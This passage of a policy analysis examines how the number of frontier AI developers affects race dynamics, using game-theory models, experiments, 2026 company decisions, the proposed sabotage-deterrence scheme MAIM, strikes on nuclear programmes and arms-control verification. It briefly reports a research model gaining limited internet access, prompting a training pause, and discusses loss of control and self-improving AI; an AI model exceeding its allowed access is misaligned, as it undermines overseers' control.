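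More teams can also lower the risk in this model. When each team knows only its own capability, with an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams, about 3.1% with three or four, 4.0% with five and 6.4% with six. The risk falls at first because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. If the teams knew one another's capabilities, the same enmity and *μ* would give a risk of 12% with two teams and 27% with five. AI companies in late 2026 are somewhere between the two cases, because public tests rank their released models but not the stronger ones they keep in-house.

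### If the best team does not always win

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) add luck to a race between two developers in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, public information often makes the race safer, because developers that learn they are far apart compete less hard.

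Under the formula in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a developer gains less from cutting safety when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If technological uncertainty is high (*σ* = 1), a developer that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85 while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 54%. If uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1), its chance rises to 82%.

The AI race may not have a single winner either. An essay in Lawfare argues that competition in military AI has no point at which one side has won, that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns, and that few AI products have the network effects that would let an early leader keep its market. If so, the prize for being first is smaller than the original model implies, and developers have less reason to take risks for it. Their care over safety, though, depends on how large they believe the prize is.

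### If a loser can also cause a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the risk depends only on the winner's safety. Emery and colleagues also give some weight to the loser's safety, and find that the risk rises as that weight grows. This is because the loser is usually the weaker developer, which cuts more corners, and because each developer relies on the other to be careful.

But if a loser's AI can cause a disaster, a developer also has a reason not to join a race it will probably lose. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues that a joint pause can then be the only equilibrium. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0.5 and a disaster 0, and every developer that races has the same independent chance of causing a disaster. A developer that races while the others pause always wins. If all race or all pause, each is equally likely to win.

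| Developers | A joint pause holds if the risk per racer is above | A race among all of them continues if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 17% |

With two developers and a risk above 33%, pausing is the only stable outcome. With five, a joint pause is stable only if the risk is above 40%, because a developer that leaves to race alone is sure of a prize it otherwise had a one-in-five chance of winning. Having more developers also makes it harder to sustain a race that includes all of them. At a risk of 30%, two developers could settle into a joint pause or a joint race, while among five, some would race and others would hold back.

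### If developers can respond to each other

Real developers can change speed when a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

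In this model, firms find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break a joint slowdown. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite because the teams in their model choose only once and cannot react to what they learn later. AI companies release models every few months, so the model with repeated choices seems closer to their situation.

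*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms release AI too early, especially when their technologies are alike, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's release. Distillation makes models more alike, so on this account it could encourage early releases as well as help followers catch up.

### Does a third or fifth developer add to the pressure?

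Most of these later models have only two developers. Among those with more, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) is the main exception to the rule that adding developers increases danger. In its model, catastrophe depends only on the least careful developer, whose technology may cross an unknown danger threshold. A single developer is the safest case in this model, two competitors are the worst, and adding more beyond two reduces recklessness.

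In Polborn's model, the benefit of being slightly more reckless is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This fraction falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a small improvement is less likely to change the winner when there are more players. But a player with less chance of the prize also loses less in a catastrophe, which encourages recklessness. Taking both effects into account, two players are worse than three only if the keenest player values winning less than it fears catastrophe.

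Polborn also lets players differ in how much they value winning. In equilibrium they all take the same risks, and the player who values winning most determines how low those risks can be. A new entrant may be that player. Suppose each player's value for winning is random between 0 and 1, where 1 equals the harm from a catastrophe. The highest value averages 0.67 with two players and 0.83 with five. At those values, going from two players to five reduces the pressure to be reckless by 9%, compared with 25% if the highest value stayed at 0.67. The model always has an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, so adding players improves safety only if they settle on a safer equilibrium.

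A year later Polborn, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda reached a different conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift toward speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

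Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect. Each lab in the model decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys them all. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with the number of labs because each lab counts only 1/*N* of the hazard it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

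| Labs | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 points | 95% | 81% |

The 75% figure for three labs is an input taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the table is useful only for comparing different numbers of labs. Five labs give the same 81% as four because research has already reached its upper limit of 95%. A rule that set one pace for all labs would reduce the risk to about 6%.

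In the baseline, Gan assumes that adding labs does not increase the total hazard if they all work at the same pace. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises with each additional lab, from one to five.

Polborn's 2025 result differs from Gan's because the two make different assumptions about the danger a careless developer creates. If one developer's recklessness sets the danger for everyone, that developer faces the full increase in risk and has a reason to hold back. If each developer adds its own separate chance of disaster, it weighs only part of the total risk. The second case seems to better describe labs that train their own models and could each lose control of one, so the theoretical evidence on balance suggests that more developers mean more risk. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and going from one developer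 to two may well matter more than going from five to six.

### When safety work also helps a developer compete

All these models assume that safety holds a team back in the race, but some safety work also improves the product. Customers do not want an AI agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Suppose each unit of safety in the original model lowers a team's score by only half a unit. The equilibrium safety level doubles, so with *e* and *μ* equal to 1 and no information, the risk falls from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. Competition then mostly threatens precautions that customers never notice, such as guarding against the theft of weights or a loss of control inside the laboratory.

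Requiring more safety work may also help less than it first appears to. When Gan raises the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk with three labs falls from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster.

### What people do in race experiments

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the winner's chance of losing everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

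Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. The opponent's previous move did predict an unsafe choice, and players took more risks when they fell behind. These last two findings come from exploratory analyses, not preregistered ones, so they need repeating. If they hold, adding developers could increase risk-taking because more of them would be behind at any time and each would see more rivals taking risks.

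Two-player experiments cannot directly test whether more competitors means less care over safety. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran similar races among three to five language models and found no consistent relationship between group size and unsafe choices. This is weak evidence about companies, partly because a small model they tested recalled the rules 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

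### How companies behaved in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

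This comes close to saying outright that competition limits how careful a company will be. But Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to competition it expected, and no rival had yet overtaken it during a pause. In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons: its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the highest security standards alone. A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for commercial reasons could have given the same explanation.

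Anthropic now says it will follow some of its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. This resembles the behaviour of the players who copied their opponent's last move. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of developers grows. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them meet it is 81% with two rivals and 25% with thirteen.

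It is unclear whether keeping the original promise would have slowed anyone else. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the number of labs. If the prize is worth three times what a lab keeps without winning, a small slowdown by one lab leads its rival to slow down when there are two labs, has no effect on rivals when there are three, and leads them to speed up, if they can, when there are four.

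OpenAI's record is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument. In August 2026 it revealed that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the AI model-hosting site Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and staff would have to stop the run if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

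OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). During that pause, Reuters reported that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI still had the second-ranked public model in November, GPT-6.2 Astra.

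OpenAI paused twice while it had at least two close rivals, and it stayed near the front. However, the pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and nobody knows how long they would have lasted without competitors. The problems behind them could have hurt OpenAI itself through lawsuits, lost customers or government intervention. Race models predict too little care mainly where the harm falls on everyone, and a company's response to its own security failures is weak evidence of how it would handle such risks.

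Better evidence would come from comparing the same company when it had few close rivals and when it had many. The number of leading companies rose from two to six in the summer of 2026, which would allow such a comparison. If competition reduces care, companies should have spent less time testing each model after that rise, though better tools could also have shortened testing. Checking this would require knowing when they finished training each model and which tests they ran before releasing it.

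## Can threats of sabotage restrain a race among several holders?

If competition makes developers careless, a foreign government could try to slow the race by threatening to disable any project that goes too far. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a system of such threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

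Most of the debate about MAIM concerns two rivals, the United States and China. With more holders, a dangerous project would have more potential saboteurs, but each holder would also have more projects to watch and more chances to attack one by mistake.

### How MAIM would work

MAIM starts from the fear that a rival will use superintelligence to dominate other states or will lose control of it. Promises would do little to ease that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

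The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors. A country that started one might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. Data centres that only serve ordinary customers are not supposed to be targets.

A worried state would begin with spying and warnings. It could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Each step would show the target that the state was willing to take the next one.

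Leaders who expect to lose a project to sabotage have less reason to start it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is believable because frontier AI is easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A country could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money that it needs for the race.

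MAIM's supporters also want governments to make the threat more predictable. They recommend telling rivals which projects would provoke an attack, building data centres far from towns, and not protecting them so heavily that rivals panic.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

Under nuclear deterrence, a state lets its rival keep nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate if the rival uses them, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to stop its rival from getting superintelligence. MAIM is therefore nonproliferation by force as well as deterrence, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb.

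*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why retaliation would come too late in a race to AGI. In its version of a nuclear standoff, a first strike costs *I* and disarms the enemy with probability *π*. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage *D* from retaliation. Striking pays only if victory is worth at least

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, victory must be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, and 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. A secure second strike therefore removes nearly all reason to attack. In the paper's AGI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't retaliate and the leader doesn't face *D*. A rival that wants to harm the leader has to do it before the leader finishes.

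A state that relies on prevention has to act on a forecast, while one that relies on retaliation can wait until it knows that an attack has happened. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ but don't think MAIM has to meet MAD's standards, because it only has to prevent a bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

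### Can rivals see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold sets out four obstacles to watching a rival's progress in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data.
- Progress may come in sudden bursts, too fast for governments to notice and respond.
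- Many laboratories, some with several sites, may be working on superintelligence at once.
- Spying on a rival to monitor its progress looks much like spying to steal its research, so it may itself cause a crisis.

DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025, illustrates the first obstacle. Its developers credited better algorithms, among other things, and it needed much less hardware than leading American models.

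Governments could misjudge a rival's progress in two ways. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold expects the fear of missing something to push both sides toward attacking early. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues described the likely result as "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

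Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also say that inspections could eventually supplement spying.

A frightened government might attack on poor evidence even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. But MAIM would make it easier to act on a bad report, because governments would prepare attacks in advance and come to regard them as legitimate. Inspections would help most, but they need the cooperation that rivals lack when they are most afraid of each other.

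### Vague red lines and uncertain attacks

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but there is no obvious point at which AI progress becomes intolerable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect a leader to exploit this with "salami slicing", advancing in steps so small that none seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

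The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because a nationwide blackout is sudden and everyone would notice it, whereas laboratories can hand over their research to AI gradually. AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Two governments could agree that fully autonomous research was intolerable and still disagree about whether a particular laboratory was doing it.

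Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the attacks would work. A cyberattack might not end a project, and a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or spread its training over many sites. The saboteur would risk retaliation, so the target could deter the sabotage. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

MAIM therefore depends on the lower steps of the ladder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. This is why MAIM's supporters want countries to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable. A government would find that hard to justify at home, because the weaknesses that let a rival sabotage a model may also let the rival steal it.

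### Would a threatened state stop?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the most damaging objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If so, a threatened state might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

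Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, stopping voluntarily is worth 0, and suffering sabotage is worth −25. If rivals have a probability *s* of stopping the project, racing is worth

100(1 − *s*) − 25*s*

The expected gain from racing is positive unless *s*, the chance that sabotage works, is above 80%. If being sabotaged were no worse for a holder than stopping, racing would be the better choice unless sabotage was certain to work. The threat is much more effective if the saboteur can also do other damage, but then the target has more reason to retaliate.

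Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. And if it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile. These are real benefits, but in the last case the project would also be harder to attack.

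In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated the odds that MAIM would work. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that set the United States back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a threat that seems plausible at each step can still be unlikely to succeed.

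### What more rivals change

Suppose several rivals are watching one project. Each independently has a 30% chance of stopping the project if it is dangerous and a 5% chance of attacking it on a false alarm if it is harmless. With *n* rivals, the chance that at least one stops a dangerous project is 1 − 0.7^*n*, and the chance that at least one attacks a harmless project is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

| Rivals | Someone stops a dangerous project | Someone attacks a harmless project |
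|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% |
| 4 | 76% | 19% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 6 | 88% | 26% |
| 7 | 92% | 30% |

More rivals make the threat of sabotage stronger, but each adds less than the one before. The first rival raises the chance of stopping a dangerous project by 30 percentage points and the risk of a mistaken attack by 5. The seventh raises the chance of stopping a dangerous project by 3.5 points and the risk of a mistaken attack by 3.7, and each later rival also adds more to the risk than to the chance of stopping a project.

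The earlier payoff example left out false alarms. In it, a state would give up its project only if its rivals had more than an 80% chance of stopping it, which takes five rivals. But rivals may also attack a harmless project by mistake. If the state loses 25 in that case too, holding back is worth less than 0, and it takes six rivals to make holding back the better choice. A threat of sabotage can deter a state only if holding back makes an attack less likely.

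Rivals are unlikely to be fully independent, however. If all four relied on the same intelligence, they would be right or wrong together, and the figures would stay close to 30% and 5%. They could also agree to act only when at least two of them had separately concluded that a project was dangerous. If the percentages are chances of raising the alarm, and sabotage always works, this rule gives four rivals a 35% chance of stopping a dangerous project and a 1.4% chance of attacking a harmless one, both better than for a single rival. But 35% is less than half the 76% chance that the four have when any of them may act alone, and rivals would have to trust one another enough to compare intelligence.

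These figures are for one project. If each of five holders has a harmless project that the other four are watching, there are 20 chances of a false alarm, and the risk that at least one leads to an attack is 64%. With two holders, the risk is 10%. Each intelligence service also has to divide its analysts among more targets when there are more holders, which probably makes each judgement worse.

Stopping one project also achieves less when there are several. If a state fears four projects equally and has an independent 30% chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all four is below 1%. Sabotaging the leader may put the runner-up in front. The saboteur gains a great deal if it is the runner-up, but otherwise it has taken the risk for a rival's benefit.

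When several rivals could sabotage a project, each would prefer that another do it, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each rival gains 2 if the project is stopped, and whoever carries out the sabotage loses 1. A lone rival would always act. If there are several and all follow the same strategy, each must be indifferent between acting and waiting, so the chance that none of the others acts must be one half. With two rivals, nobody acts 25% of the time. With four, nobody acts 40% of the time.

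Free-riding matters less if one state is much more afraid than the others, because it will act without waiting for them. That state doesn't have to hold frontier AI. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China, because Russia can't compete in AI by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it couldn't disrupt or steal its rivals' models. If Russia had the same independent chance as China of deciding to act and succeeding, Delaney's estimate would rise from 25% to about 40%.

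### Does it matter who did it?

Wildeford and Delaney list doubtful attribution among MAIM's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason not to start a project even if it could never identify the saboteur.

Attribution matters little to the first decision to build, but it matters a good deal afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to signal that the target has crossed a line. A target with one rival knows who sent the signal even if nobody claims responsibility, but a target with four has to guess whose line it crossed and what would satisfy that state. It may not even be sure that it was sabotaged, since training runs can fail for ordinary reasons.

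Anonymity makes sabotage safer for the saboteur, which reduces the temptation to leave it to others. But it also raises the risk that the target will retaliate against the wrong state, and it gives a third party a chance to provoke a war between two others, known as a catalytic war. More holders therefore make it easier to get away with a first act of sabotage but harder to end the crisis that follows.

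### Strikes on nuclear programmes

The best historical evidence comes from states that attacked nuclear programmes or considered doing so. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson use declassified files to show how American officials debated covert action and air strikes against China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964. President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that an attack would probably only buy time.

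In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. American intelligence analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the one China tested in October used enriched uranium.

Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites. A Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react, and the Nixon administration made clear that it opposed an attack. The two superpowers had each wanted to stop China, but at different times. A second potential attacker did not double the danger to China, because each superpower cared what the other would do.

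Iranian aircraft slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, and Israel destroyed it in June 1981, before it had started operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the Israeli raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, and ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb. Inspectors discovered the scale of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria, by contrast, never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

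Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns across all such cases. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they found that attacks had delayed nuclear programmes in a few cases, but the long-term delays were fairly modest.

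Iran has since become the largest test. In June 2025 Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged most of its uranium enrichment plants (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). American officials estimated that the strikes had set Iran back about two years, while a leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months. The strikes did not resolve the conflict. A second, much larger war began on 28 February 2026, and the attackers hit nuclear sites again (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

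That February the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of further processing. Jakes (2026) reports in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* that, more than five months into the war, officials and experts thought it might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli expert interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), was more positive about the delay but agreed that Iran could rebuild.

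The attacks also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Iran has declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material (The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026)). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). The Pentagon has hurried to test bombs that may reach deeper than those it dropped in 2025 (Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026)).

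### What the record suggests about AI

Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran in September 2025, three months after the first strikes. Later events weaken the case for MAIM. Its supporters want sabotage to lead to more transparency, but Iran's government responded to attack by shutting inspectors out. An AI developer under attack would probably respond similarly, by moving work to hidden or better-protected sites. Its rivals would then know less about its progress and have more reason to fear it.

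A short delay could matter more in AI, though. Six months is a small part of a nuclear programme that takes decades, but it is about the gap between American and Chinese models. The delay would last only if the target could not quickly use its models elsewhere. Iran kept its uranium through two wars, and a developer that lost its chips would probably keep its weights and its knowledge of how to train another model.

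Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons when other states attacked them, whereas the United States and China both have them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as hard to imagine either country going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless, and predicts that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Either country might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. A conflict over Taiwan could also make attacks on AI projects seem less extreme.

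*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, similarly judges the probability of a war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This fits Israel's attacks on Iraq and Iran, since Israel is the only nuclear power in the Middle East. If this is right, the most dangerous moment may be when a second holder is about to join the first. Four existing holders would have much less to defend against a fifth, because none of them would have a monopoly to lose.

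### Resilience instead of sabotage

RAND researchers have recently proposed that states prepare to withstand a rival's AI instead of threatening to destroy it. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will let one country dominate the rest. He wants the United States and China to watch each other closely, keep up in research, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also disperse and protect their data centres and strengthen their cybersecurity and essential services.

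*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar for the United States. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whoever reached AGI first. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Dispersed and hidden data centres would be harder to attack but also harder to monitor, so a suspicious rival might fear them more. And if a recursion produced superintelligence within months, better cybersecurity might offer little protection against it. Mazarr's approach is therefore safer if progress is gradual, as he expects, but much riskier if it is not.

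Resilience has an advantage when there are many holders, because a country that protects its own networks gains some safety from every rival at once, including those it has not identified, and does not have to decide which of five foreign projects is dangerous. Promises not to attack work less well with many holders. Two governments could promise not to attack each other, but a third that had promised nothing could still sabotage either of them and leave the other to take the blame.

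## How does the number of holders affect whether limits can be agreed and checked?

A government that agrees to limit its AI wants its rivals to accept similar limits and wants a way to check that they comply. Each new holder makes both harder to get, although an agreement may not need every holder to join.

### Why larger groups find it harder to cooperate

Kenneth Oye gives three reasons why cooperation is harder in larger groups in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985). One is that it is harder to find terms that suit everybody. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, two governments had to find a way out that both could accept. In 1914, it was much harder even to work out which governments mattered and what each wanted.

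A larger group is also more likely to include a state that breaks the agreement. A state might do so because it cares little about the future, fails to control its own officials, or cannot tell whether others are cheating.

Finally, with more holders it is harder to punish a cheat without hurting the others. If one of two rivals breaks a limit on missiles, the other can build more in reply, and only the cheat is worse off. If one of five breaks it, a state that builds more in reply also threatens the three that kept to the limit, and they may start building too.

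In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) works out when a threat of punishment stops being believable. Suppose that each state that limits its AI gives up 3.5 units of benefit, and that every state, including that one, gains 1 unit as a result. If no state limits its AI, every state gets 0.

| States | Each gets if all hold back | If one leaves, each of the others gets | The one that leaves gets |
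|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 14 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 13 |

If one of four states leaves the agreement, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would abandon it. The state that left would end up with 0 instead of 3, so it has good reason to stay. If one of five leaves, the other four still gain by continuing, so nobody would believe their threat to stop. Each state therefore does better by leaving and letting the others bear the burden.

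If a state's restraint costs it *c* and benefits every state by *d*, an agreement among all *n* states can be self-enforcing only when *n* is at most *c*/*d* + 1. The maximum number of states therefore varies by problem, and Barrett finds that three can be too many for some problems and 200 few enough for others. But large self-enforcing agreements achieve little, because restraint costs each state nearly as much as it gains from everyone's restraint.

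AI may not fit this example, which assumes that each state's restraint is useful whatever the others do. If one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone, restraint by four states would be worth much less after a fifth left. The four would then have good reason to stop holding back. This makes their threat to do so believable, but it also means one departure could end the agreement.

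States can change these incentives. Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members, so a country that stays out loses some trade with members. Oye describes how NATO members and Japan used CoCom to agree on a list of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet Union. The list made clear what counted as cheating, so nobody had to retaliate over sales of other goods. An AI agreement could borrow both ideas by supplying chips only to members and defining exactly which training runs it forbids.

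### Who inspects whom

If *n* holders all inspect one another, they need *n*(*n* − 1) inspection arrangements, because each inspects *n* − 1 others. A central inspectorate needs only *n*.

| Holders | Mutual inspection | Central inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 14 | 182 | 14 |

More inspections also mean more mistakes. Suppose each pairing of an inspector with a holder has an independent 2% chance per year of producing a false accusation. The chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 4% if two holders inspect each other and 33% if five do. If a central inspectorate inspects all five instead, the chance is 10%.

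A central inspectorate works only if every holder trusts it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, who wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid his weapons programmes and protected him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

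Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival would do better to attack it. In a simplified version of their model, a secret weapons programme costs *k* and succeeds in a given period with probability *λ*. If it doesn't succeed, monitoring catches it with probability *τ*. Success gains the cheat *G*. Either way its rivals find out, and the cheat loses *S*, its reward for complying. A state complies if

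(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

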